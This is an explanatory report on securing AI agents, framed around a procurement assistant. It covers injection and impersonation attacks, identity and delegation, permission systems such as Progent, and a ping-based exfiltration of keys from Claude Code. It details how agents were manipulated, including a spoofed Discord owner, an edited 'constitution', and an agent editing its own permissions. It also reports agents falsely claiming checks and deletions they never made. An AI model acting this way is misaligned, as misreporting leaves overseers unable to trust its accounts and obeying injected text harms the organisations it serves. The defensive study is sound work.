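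Attack success rose sharply at the third level, and He et al. conclude that the chance to verify is the main defence. But the attacker also knew much more about the user at that level, so their design doesn't quite show this. Even when agents could verify claims, they checked only 14.5% of them on average, and the best agent, DeepSeek-v4, checked 31.6%. They were no more careful when real contacts made honest requests. Most models completed more than 86% of these tasks, but they verified the request before completing the task in fewer than 28% of cases.

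Agents also reported checks and other actions that never happened. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false claims in the Chinese tasks, for example that it had already called the police. If the procurement assistant reports that it has telephoned a supplier, the company needs the telephone system's record to confirm the call. It is even safer to have the finance system block new bank details until that record exists, so the check doesn't depend on the assistant remembering to make it.

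### What phishing training does for people

Companies also train their clerks to recognise fraud, but large field trials suggest that the usual training achieves little. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. The half who were shown a training page whenever they fell for one went on to take more dangerous actions, such as entering a password, than the half who were not (2,730 against 2,155). The page may have given people a false sense of security, since 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe. Short warnings above suspicious emails worked much better. Employees who received them took 998 dangerous actions, compared with 2,994 among employees who received no warnings.

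Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Four groups got different kinds of training when they clicked on the link, while a fifth saw only an error page. This training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. How recently an employee had taken the annual security course made no measurable difference to the failure rate.

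The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Like the agents that Tan and colleagues tested, people seem vulnerable to messages that look like ordinary office business.

The effect was weak partly because employees hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Some trials found larger benefits, and *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists one from 2017 in which mindfulness training worked better than teaching rules. In a follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training reduced failures slightly. But as Ho and colleagues note, emails that only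 warned staff about the consequences of failing worked just as well, so the benefit may come mainly from the reminder.

### What follows for training models

Training may work better on a model than it did on the employees in these trials, because a developer changes the model itself, using thousands of examples, and the model can't skip the training. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that OpenAI trains an automated attacker to discover new injections, then retrains its agent model to resist them. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from such an attacker and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates can't be compared directly with the employees' failure rates, because the employees faced a different kind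 of attack.

Models can learn to resist a fraudster's story too. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept improving, and attack success fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. They rewarded the model at each step, including for checking a claim. In a smaller test that gave the reward only at the end of each conversation, the model learned to refuse, but the share of claims it checked dropped from 25.2% to 14.2%.

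With an added safety instruction, GPT-5.4 complied with only 0.6% of requests based on fraudulent stories, but it also refused 55% of honest requests, which makes it a poor assistant. Attackers still succeeded in 45% of cases when they combined their story with planted commands.

More specific instructions may have fewer drawbacks. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's email combined an authorised task with a request to write to an outsider, which the principal hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the principal added that messages to outsiders needed the principal's approval, the rates fell to zero and 12%. A clerk might infer such limits from the job, but the procurement assistant should therefore have them stated in its standing instructions. GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12% of cases, so an instruction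 alone isn't always enough.

The phishing trials are more useful as a guide to testing. Ho and colleagues needed a control group and several different emails because an easy email makes any training look good. Easy emails can also make models look good. All six agents that Tan and colleagues first tested caught every phishing email from older public collections, but four of them often failed against emails adapted to the agents.

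### What a retry costs

A fraudster who fails to deceive a clerk by telephone has lost some time and perhaps an opportunity, because the clerk may recognise the voice next time. Sending an AI assistant another email takes almost no time or money. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

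Attempts on an agent are often not independent. One failure is often evidence that the next attempt will fail too, because the same model is reading a similar email under the same instructions. Suppose the 1% success rate is an average across deployments, and the attack never works on half of them but works 2% of the time on the other half. After 100 attempts on each deployment, the attacker has succeeded in 43% of them. If instead the attack always works on one deployment in a hundred and never works on the rest, the figure stays at 1% however often the attacker tries.

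Measured results lie between these extremes. In the Gray Swan test that The Decoder reported, attackers with ten tries at Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time, close to the 38% expected if the tries were independent. Those with a hundred tries succeeded far less often than independence would predict. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, the success rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts if they were independent, but VentureBeat reported that it was still below 80% after 200.

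People's failures cluster as well. Employees in Lain's trial each received eight simulated emails and clicked on 5.67% of them overall. If the clicks had been independent, 37% of employees would have clicked at least once. Only 32% did, because some people clicked repeatedly.

An attacker who learns from failures can do far better than the formula predicts. In the May 2026 experiments, the prepared emails fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. At that rate, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of 45 independent attempts would succeed, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7% of cases with at most 45 attempts. Most of the gain came from better emails rather than persistence, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Limiting how many emails a stranger can send would help against blind repetition, but much less against someone who has practised on a copy of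 the assistant.

### Memory and shared weakness

A clerk who receives one strange invoice looks more carefully at the next and may warn colleagues. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery. They estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, the first report would come within five minutes.

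An assistant that starts each task with a fresh prompt has no record of earlier attempts to deceive it unless the company provides one. Access to past interactions can help. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let agents see a sender's earlier, legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0% of later requests that went beyond its authority, compared with 29.9% without the history. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. But an attacker can also create such a history by sending harmless requests for weeks before a harmful one.

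Agents can report attacks too, if told to. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked their two models to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections. The ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of them, but SecAlign, which is trained to resist injections, flagged only 54.6%. A company that uses a model like SecAlign may be safe from a particular email without learning that someone is attacking it.

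The other large difference is that copies of a model share its weaknesses. Employees vary in what deceives them, so even the vacation notice that worked best at UC San Diego Health failed with more than two thirds of the staff. If a thousand companies run procurement assistants on the same model with similar instructions, an email that deceives one assistant has a good chance of deceiving the others. Success isn't certain, because the prompts differ and the model's output varies from run to run, but the attacker can develop the email once and send it to every company.

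Even switching to another developer's model gives only partial protection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, to other models. The emails worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. In the TRAP benchmark, an average of 82.5% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 also beat other models, compared with 39.1% of those developed against the weaker DeepSeek-R1. An attacker therefore does best to develop attacks against the strongest model available.

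Asking a colleague is a natural precaution for a clerk who receives an approval by email, but it helps an AI assistant less if the colleague is a copy of itself. The copy would read the same forged approval with the same habits of judgement, so its agreement adds little. A human colleague might remember that the purchasing manager is on leave, or telephone the supplier, and so bring information that the email's author doesn't control.

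## Can an agent have an identity and be held accountable like a user?

When a purchasing clerk pays a stranger, the company can look up whose account approved the payment and ask her what happened. It can do this because she had to type a username (identification) and prove it was hers with a password or a key on her phone (authentication). The finance system then checked what her account was allowed to do (authorisation) and recorded her name beside the payment. Tracing an action back to whoever performed it is called attribution. If the records are good enough that she can't credibly deny the action, security specialists call this non-repudiation.

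An agent can go through the same steps, since software has long used secret keys to prove its identity. But while the clerk's account belongs to only one person, a payment by the procurement assistant may depend on the developer who trained the model, the company that wrote the assistant's instructions, the manager who gave it the task and whoever wrote the email it read.

### One payment in three logs

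Suppose a manager called Keller asks the assistant to process the morning's invoices, and at 10:14 it pays a stranger €18,400 on a false invoice. The finance system's log entry for the payment depends on how the assistant logged in.

| How the assistant logs in | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| With Keller's own login | 10:14, *keller* approved payment 7731, €18,400 |
| With a shared service account | 10:14, *svc-purchasing* approved payment 7731, €18,400 |
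| With its own identity and a recorded delegation | 10:14, *procurement-assistant*, acting for *keller* under grant 318 (approve invoices, 10:10 to 10:20), approved payment 7731, €18,400 |

Letting the assistant borrow Keller's login is the quickest option to set up. She gives it her password, or runs it on her own computer, where it can use the sessions she has already opened. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes this as the most pressing threat to agent systems today. The Foundation maintains login standards used across the internet. Members of its working group report that private equity firms have let assistants log in as partners to examine possible acquisitions, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are anecdotes from people who work on identity systems,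 but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments from a wider group, also describes sharing credentials with agents as common.

If Keller denies approving the payment, the log can't show whether she is telling the truth. A dishonest manager could also make a payment herself and blame the assistant. The borrowed login also makes it harder to notice a thief using Keller's account, because the usual alerts depend on the account being used by one person with steady habits.

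A service account distinguishes software from staff, but if a reporting program and three agents all use *svc-purchasing*, the log doesn't show which of them made the payment. Programs often log in with an API key, a fixed string that works like a password, and anyone who obtains the key can use it. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) examined nine agents at a healthcare technology company and found 12 API keys in one agent's start-up file. Another agent kept its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read. A payment under *svc-purchasing* might not come from any of the company's programs.

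Giving the assistant its own identity means giving it an account that nobody and nothing else uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The OpenID Foundation calls distinct identities its most important recommendation. With a separate account for the assistant, the company can see that the assistant made the payment, and that Keller had authorised it to approve invoices at the time. The company can also shut the assistant out without locking Keller out of her account.

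### How a delegated token works

Many websites already use a standard called OAuth when an app wants access to somebody's calendar. It lets a program act for a person without knowing the person's password. For the procurement assistant, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The harness contacts the company's authorisation server, proves the assistant's identity with its key, and asks for permission to approve invoices on Keller's behalf.
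2. Keller logs in to the authorisation server herself, sees what the assistant wants to do, and agrees. An administrator may instead have agreed in advance for the whole department.
3. The server issues a token, a short piece of digitally signed data. It names the assistant, Keller, the system that should accept it, the permitted actions (the scope) and an expiry time.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request. The finance system checks the signature, scope and expiry time, and copies the names into its log.
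5. When the token expires, the harness has to ask for another. The server can refuse if Keller has withdrawn her permission or left the company.

Some OAuth tokens do not name both the program and the person. The "on-behalf-of" pattern links the two, but the OpenID Foundation considers many current implementations too coarse for agents.

The expiry time matters because most tokens work for whoever holds them. The Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent tasks expire within minutes. Its members have seen companies store agent tokens that remained valid for four months, which makes them little better than permanent keys. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

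The token should also stay out of the prompt, because a stranger could trick the model into revealing it. In Maiti's design, a separate program holds the agent's credentials, adds the right one to each outgoing request and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent can still make requests through this program, but can't steal the credentials and use them elsewhere.

### When agents delegate to other agents

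Suppose the procurement assistant passes an invoice to a second agent that checks contracts, which then asks a payment agent to approve it. If the assistant passes its own token down the chain, the finance system's log attributes the payment agent's action to the assistant. If the payment agent uses its own token, the log omits Keller and the other two agents. The OpenID Foundation describes a similar four-step chain in which the last service may see only that the request came from "Agent D".

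Token exchange is one remedy. At each handover, an agent exchanges its token at the authorisation server for one issued to the next agent. The new token records the chain of handovers so far and allows no more than the old one did. The contract-checking agent might then get permission only to read contracts, so it couldn't ask anyone to approve a payment in Keller's name. The Foundation wants the logs to show who issued each token, which person started the chain, how the permissions shrank along the way and whether the last system accepted the request. Standards bodies are developing "transaction tokens" to carry this information, but few systems used them in March 2026.

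Even a complete chain shows only who called whom. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. The agent that approved it may have worked correctly from a figure that another agent made up several steps earlier.

OAuth is also designed for one person granting access to one program, whereas the procurement assistant serves a department. The Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when an agent acts for a chat channel of twelve people. Limiting the agent to what all twelve may do will often make it useless, but letting it do whatever any of them may do means a trainee can use the director's permissions. The company could apply the permissions of whoever made the current request, but when an invoice arrives by email, nobody inside the company has made one.

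It is also unclear what counts as the same agent. A clerk is still the same person after a training course, but a company can replace an assistant's model or rewrite its instructions and keep the account name. Two agents that run on the same model can behave very differently if their instructions differ, and the Foundation points out that existing identity systems can't represent this difference. An investigator who wants to know why *procurement-assistant* paid a stranger in March therefore needs to know which model and instructions the account was using at the time.

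### NIST's identity project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) put many of these questions to the industry in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The centre asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last only as long as a task, how an agent can prove its authority to act for someone, and how a log can tie its actions to a human authorisation. It proposes to build on existing standards such as OAuth, which the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, already uses. It plans to produce a practice guide based on working examples from its laboratories.

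The project will begin with agents inside organisations, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It won't at first cover agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help the procurement assistant identify an agent writing on behalf of an unknown supplier.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November. The August blog post, which drew on these responses, identified mostly old problems, such as shared credentials, keys that stay valid for too long and overly broad access. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens. The second post in the blog series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

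The demonstration was still only planned in November. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a request for more. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) A draft project description is still to come. A company can give its agents identities today using established standards, but it can't yet copy a design that NIST has built and tested.

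### Six agents on a chat server

Giving the assistant an identity lets other systems recognise it. The assistant also has to recognise the people who give it orders, and several agents failed to do so in *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues.

In early 2026 the researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to one of two Discord servers. The agents could run commands and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper presents eleven main case studies, nearly all failures, and five further cases in which the agents mostly resisted.

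Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures can happen, and one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The study doesn't show how often such failures occur, and agents with fewer powers or newer models might do better.

In one case, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner on Discord by changing their display name. Discord gives every user a permanent ID number and a display name that the user can change at any time. The agent, Ash, had refused the researcher's requests for other people's information and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the ID number hadn't changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner.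 On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

Discord had the researcher's correct ID number throughout. The attack worked because the model judged who was speaking by the name and the tone of the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. Having the harness compare the ID numbers before the model reads the message would be safer still, because the wording of a message can't change the result of a fixed comparison. The procurement assistant needs the same protection when an email arrives under Keller's name.

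Besides recognising people, an agent needs firm rules about what each of them may ask for. The agents in the study carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless the request looked openly suspicious. One non-owner claimed to be in a hurry, and the agent Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash sent him nine that were unrelated to him.

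### Whose text moved the agent

Another researcher, Negev Taglicht, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on an outside website where Taglicht could still edit it. He added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one of them, the "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Taglicht also added a list of banned members, and when he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also shared the constitution with other agents without being asked.

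A perfect log would correctly show that Ash removed those people, but not that it was following rules that someone other than its owner had slipped into a document. Authentication proves which agent acted without establishing whose text prompted the action.

The log entry for the €18,400 payment would likewise be completely accurate but contain no trace of the stranger, even if the assistant had its own identity and a recorded delegation. The entry would look the same if misalignment or a simple mistake had caused the payment. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the attacker's actions also appear in the log under a trusted agent's identity, which delays detection.

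A log doesn't identify a fraudster who deceives a clerk or an agent. The clerk can describe the fraudster's telephone call, but an agent's account may be wrong even about its own actions. An agent named Ash once told a researcher that it had deleted a secret she had emailed to it. It had only reset its own email program, and its owner could still see the message in the mailbox.

Booth and colleagues propose tracking the prompts and data that an agent receives. If the company saved the assistant's full prompt from 10:14, an investigator could find the stranger's email and its hidden passage. But the prompt might contain dozens of other documents, and the record wouldn't show which of them led to the payment. The investigator could test the email's effect by rerunning the task with and without it. Each version would need many runs, because a model can act differently on the same prompt. If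 the assistant paid in 40 of 50 runs with the email and in none of 50 without it, the email would almost certainly be the cause. The company can run this test only if it has kept the tool results and instructions from that day and still has access to the same version of the model.

Some proposals would make the origin of the text matter less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to NIST's concept paper, ties each authorisation to a stated intent and traces it back to a person through a chain of signatures. The Foundation reports near-perfect resistance to injection on standard benchmarks, because an injected instruction can't change what the person authorised. If Keller had authorised the assistant only to pay invoices, the stranger couldn't get it to send out contracts. The scheme would stop the false invoice only if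 her authorisation also specified which invoices or suppliers to pay.

### Who answers for the agent

Once a company knows that a clerk made a bad payment through carelessness or dishonesty, it can warn her, dismiss her or take her to court, and fear of this makes most clerks careful. The assistant has no job or savings to lose. The company can revoke its identity, and the OpenID Foundation wants companies to be able to do so immediately, but this only stops that assistant from making more payments. If the company gives the same model a new account and the same instructions, the new assistant will have the same weaknesses. To prevent more bad payments, someone has to change the model, the instructions or the permissions.

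Shapira and colleagues use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and they distinguish an agent's owner, who configures and controls it, from the provider of its model. In a company, the owner's role is usually divided between the manager who assigns the agent's tasks and the organisation that deploys it. Each of them controls something different, which is a reasonable guide to what each should be accountable for.

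Keller chooses the assistant's tasks and how to describe them. If she set it a target for overdue invoices that led it to approve disputed ones, she is partly at fault. The company connected a mailbox open to strangers to a system that pays out money, and chose to let the assistant pay accounts it had never paid before. It had reason to expect something like the false invoice, since the NCSC and others have warned publicly that prompt injections will sometimes succeed. The developer trained the model, and only the developer can retrain it if it ignores a clear instruction or invents a discount. The stranger is the most to blame, but the company may never identify them.

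These shares of responsibility overlap, and the study doesn't settle how to divide them. An agent called Jarvis refused a person's request for a Social Security number in its owner's email, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole message. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the breach lies with the person who requested the email or with whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards.

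Recording a person's name beside every action doesn't mean they can answer for it. If the log records that the assistant made 4,000 payments a month on Keller's authority, but she saw none of them, she is accountable in name only. The insurance adjusters are worse off, because the log records them as deciding claims they may never have read.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. For the procurement assistant, the company could name a manager who has the time to review its work and the power to restrict it or switch it off, and appoint a successor when that manager leaves. The company could also agree with the developer in advance who pays for each kind of failure, because after a loss each side will have a reason to blame the other.

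## Do limited permissions stop a manipulated agent?

Making someone responsible for payments doesn't prevent bad ones, so companies also limit in advance how much harm each account can do. A purchasing clerk can approve invoices but can't open the payroll files, so a fraudster who deceives her can't reach those files through her account. Similar limits reduce the damage an AI agent can do, but they are harder to set because the permissions an agent needs change from one request to the next. Even when the limits are set correctly, an attacker can do harm with the permissions the agent needs.

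### Least privilege and complete mediation

The usual principles for limiting access go back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which listed eight. One of them, least privilege, gives users and programs only the permissions they need, which limits the damage from an accident or error. It also helps investigators, because if only two programs can approve payments, they have only those programs to examine after a bad payment.

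Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the user soon complains, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed.

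These principles already cover programs as well as people, so they need no rewording for agents. The difficulty is deciding which permissions a job requires. Someone can work that out in advance for a clerk or a payroll program, but an agent's job depends on each request.

### The confused deputy

A program can have only the permissions it needs and still misuse them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

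Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics on Tymshare's authority and debugging information on the customer's, but had no way to tell the operating system which it was using. He recommends "capabilities", unforgeable references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without access to the billing file could not direct the output there.

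Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two parties and couldn't keep the two apart. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as the same problem, because the agent uses its own authority to carry out a request from a source that has none. But Hardy's remedy is difficult to apply inside a language model. The compiler's programmers knew which part of their code wrote for Tymshare and which wrote for the customer. The procurement assistant's model reads instructions from Keller, the purchasing manager, and an email from a stranger as one stream of tokens, and its request to approve a payment doesn't show which of them prompted it.

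### Why the permission check passes

The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how this can happen in a company. The procurement agent has broad access to the organisation's systems, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. Without triggering an alert, the attacker uses crafted requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

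When a payment request arrives, the finance system checks whether the procurement agent may approve payments. The agent has that permission, so the check passes. The account and key are also correct. The only thing wrong with the request is its purpose, which the check doesn't cover.

The agencies advise organisations to verify an agent's identity and authorisation at every request. In another of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and saves the results. An attacker who has taken over one of its components can then use the saved results to reach sensitive account functions. Fresh checks would help in that case, and also if Keller had left the company that morning. But if the finance system checks only whether the assistant may approve payments, repeating the check won't stop a false invoice. The system also has to check details such as what Keller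 asked for and whose account will receive the money.

A list of forbidden actions wouldn't solve this either. One of Siu's co-authors thought of a legitimate reason for each of the 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two prompt injection benchmarks. For example, an attacker might want to change the recipient of a recurring payment, but so might a user whose landlord has changed banks. Some of the reasons are a little strained, such as splitting a $30,000 transfer into smaller ones to stay under a daily limit. But changing a payee is ordinary work in a purchasing department, so the company has to allow it in some tasks and block it in others.

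### Why job roles fit agents badly

A role gives its holder permission for everything the job might involve. A clerk who can approve payments keeps that permission even while she is looking up a delivery date. This rarely matters, because a sentence in a supplier's letter won't usually make her stop and pay somebody. An AI assistant with the same role also keeps the permission during unrelated tasks, and a sentence in an email may be enough to make it pay.

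If Keller asks for a summary of the week's email, the assistant only needs to read email. If she then asks it to pay an invoice, it needs to read a contract and approve one payment. Least privilege would give it different permissions for each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at several universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers know what the app is for and can ask the user for suitable permissions at installation. An agent gets its task from the user in ordinary language, and the task may develop as the agent works.

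Companies can't rely on agents to avoid tools that are more powerful than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools for tasks that a less powerful tool could handle. Most of the models still chose overly powerful tools fairly often, and more often after a tool had failed.

### Permissions for each task and each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that sets new permissions for each task and checks every tool call against them. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each with four parts:

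- an effect, either "allow" or "forbid";
- the tool to which the rule applies;
- conditions on the call's arguments, the values that the model fills in, such as a recipient or an amount;
- a fallback for blocked calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message to the model.

"Forbid" rules take priority over "allow" rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose Keller asks the procurement assistant to pay invoice 2291 from a supplier called Orlo, up to €6,000, if the price matches the contract. The policy for this task might be:

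| Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read email | The sender is Orlo |
| Allow | Read contract | The supplier is Orlo |
| Allow | Approve payment | The invoice is 2291 and the amount is at most €6,000 |

If planted text leads the model to request payment of invoice 7731, Progent blocks the request. It also blocks an attempt to send the contract to a stranger, because no rule allows the assistant to send messages. This works even if the model is completely fooled, because the program that compares requests with the rules doesn't read the email.

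Nobody has time to write such a policy for every request, so Progent has a language model do it. This model first sees only Keller's request and the list of tools, so outsiders can't influence the initial policy. As the assistant works, the policy model can propose changes. For example, after the assistant has read the contract, the policy model might restrict the payment to the bank account named there. If a site manager has to confirm the delivery, it might also propose letting the assistant write to him.

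Progent applies a policy change automatically if it narrows the agent's permissions and submits it for approval if it expands them. A change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. Persuasive text doesn't affect the solver, so even if an injection manipulates the policy model, the agent can't gain a permission without approval. Shi and colleagues call this property "monotonic confinement".

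Even with this guarantee, the remaining permissions may be the wrong ones. The first policy for invoice 2291 allows payment to any account. If a forged email in Orlo's name gives a stranger's account, the policy model might treat the email as genuine and restrict the payment to that account. This counts as a narrowing, so Progent would apply it without asking anyone. The company would be no worse off than under the first policy, which already allowed payment to the stranger's account, but it would still lose the money.

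The company can prevent this with a rule that holds for every task. Progent calls such rules generic policies, and a policy written for a single task can't allow what they forbid. If a generic policy forbids payments to any account that isn't on file, the assistant can't pay the stranger, whatever either model outputs. The rule works only if the assistant can't add accounts to the file.

### How well Progent worked

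Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. They used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many normal tasks with Progent as without it.

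Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. No attack succeeded when a careful reviewer checked the initial policy and every expansion. But the researchers assumed that this reviewer would reject malicious recipients, so this result shows what an ideal reviewer could achieve. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few updates to check.

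Comparing Progent with a simpler defence shows why the conditions on arguments matter. The simpler defence used a model to choose which tools a task needed and removed the rest. It let through more attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work. If a task involves sending one email to Orlo, such a filter must either remove the email tool or let the agent write to anybody.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist most of AgentDojo's published attacks without added defences. The results are therefore more useful as evidence of what happens once a model is fooled. Progent also helped models that were already fairly resistant, reducing the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. The researchers tried three kinds of attack aimed at Progent itself, including text that told the policy model to permit the attacker's tools, and success rates rose only slightly.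 But this was a limited test, and attacks designed for a particular defence have broken many defences that passed earlier tests.

The benchmark results also leave out attacks that stay within the agent's task. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo tasks in which planted text steers a travel agent towards a different, real hotel. They argue that a person couldn't spot this either, and that Progent isn't meant to stop it because booking either hotel needs the same permission. Purchasing departments have to worry about such attacks, though, because favouring one supplier over another is a common kind of procurement fraud.

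*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent writes to its user, for example by getting it to leave an invoice out of a summary. It warns too that planted text may cause a policy update to loosen the limits. Progent's current version detects any loosening, but detection protects the company only if someone then refuses the change.

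### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agent developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, as Progent does. Operating systems already treat programs this way. A program can request anything, including another user's files, but the operating system decides whether to grant the request, so the system stays secure even if the program is malicious.

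For an agent, a reference monitor, which is a component outside the model, makes that decision by checking every requested action against the security policy before it happens. The monitor can have several parts. For the procurement assistant, the harness could check outgoing messages and the finance system could check payments, as long as the assistant has no other way to send a message or make a payment. The check doesn't have to account for why the assistant requested an action. If the policy forbids paying disputed invoices, the monitor blocks those payments whether a stranger has manipulated the assistant or the assistant is trying to shorten its list of overdue invoices.

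To show what happens without such a design, the paper analyses eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. It sorts the attacks by the security principles they violated, and most violated more than one.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: private data must not reach unauthorised places | 11 | ChatGPT Operator copied a user's personal details from one website into an attacker's page |
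| Least privilege | 6 | The programming agent Devin made its whole file system accessible from the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without removing hidden control codes |
| Tamper resistance: untrusted components must not alter the security system | 2 | The programming agent Amp edited its own settings so that it could run an attacker's commands |
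| Human weak link: the design must allow for human mistakes | 2 | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal, a trick that also works on people |

The counts depend partly on judgement. The paper's text also lists excess privilege as a cause of SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory, but its table doesn't. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and many were designed to leak data, so the counts don't show how common each violation is among attacks in general.

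Even so, the company should keep the procurement assistant's rules where the assistant can't change them. Amp's agent could edit the settings file that listed its own permissions, so the list offered no protection once an attacker controlled the agent. Tighter permissions would have done little against some of the attacks. ChatGPT Operator needed to read pages and fill in forms to do its job, so preventing that leak would have required control over where the data could go after the agent had read it.

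### A permission that looked harmless

One of the eleven attacks, in 2025, was on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked the user before running most commands that could send data to unknown places. To avoid constant questions, it ran some commands without asking, including `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable.

Rehberger hid instructions in a code file to make Claude Code read secret keys from another file on the developer's computer and then ping an internet address containing those keys. Before `ping` can contact a computer, it has to look up the address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. That lookup sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. No command sent a file, and Claude Code never asked the user for approval.

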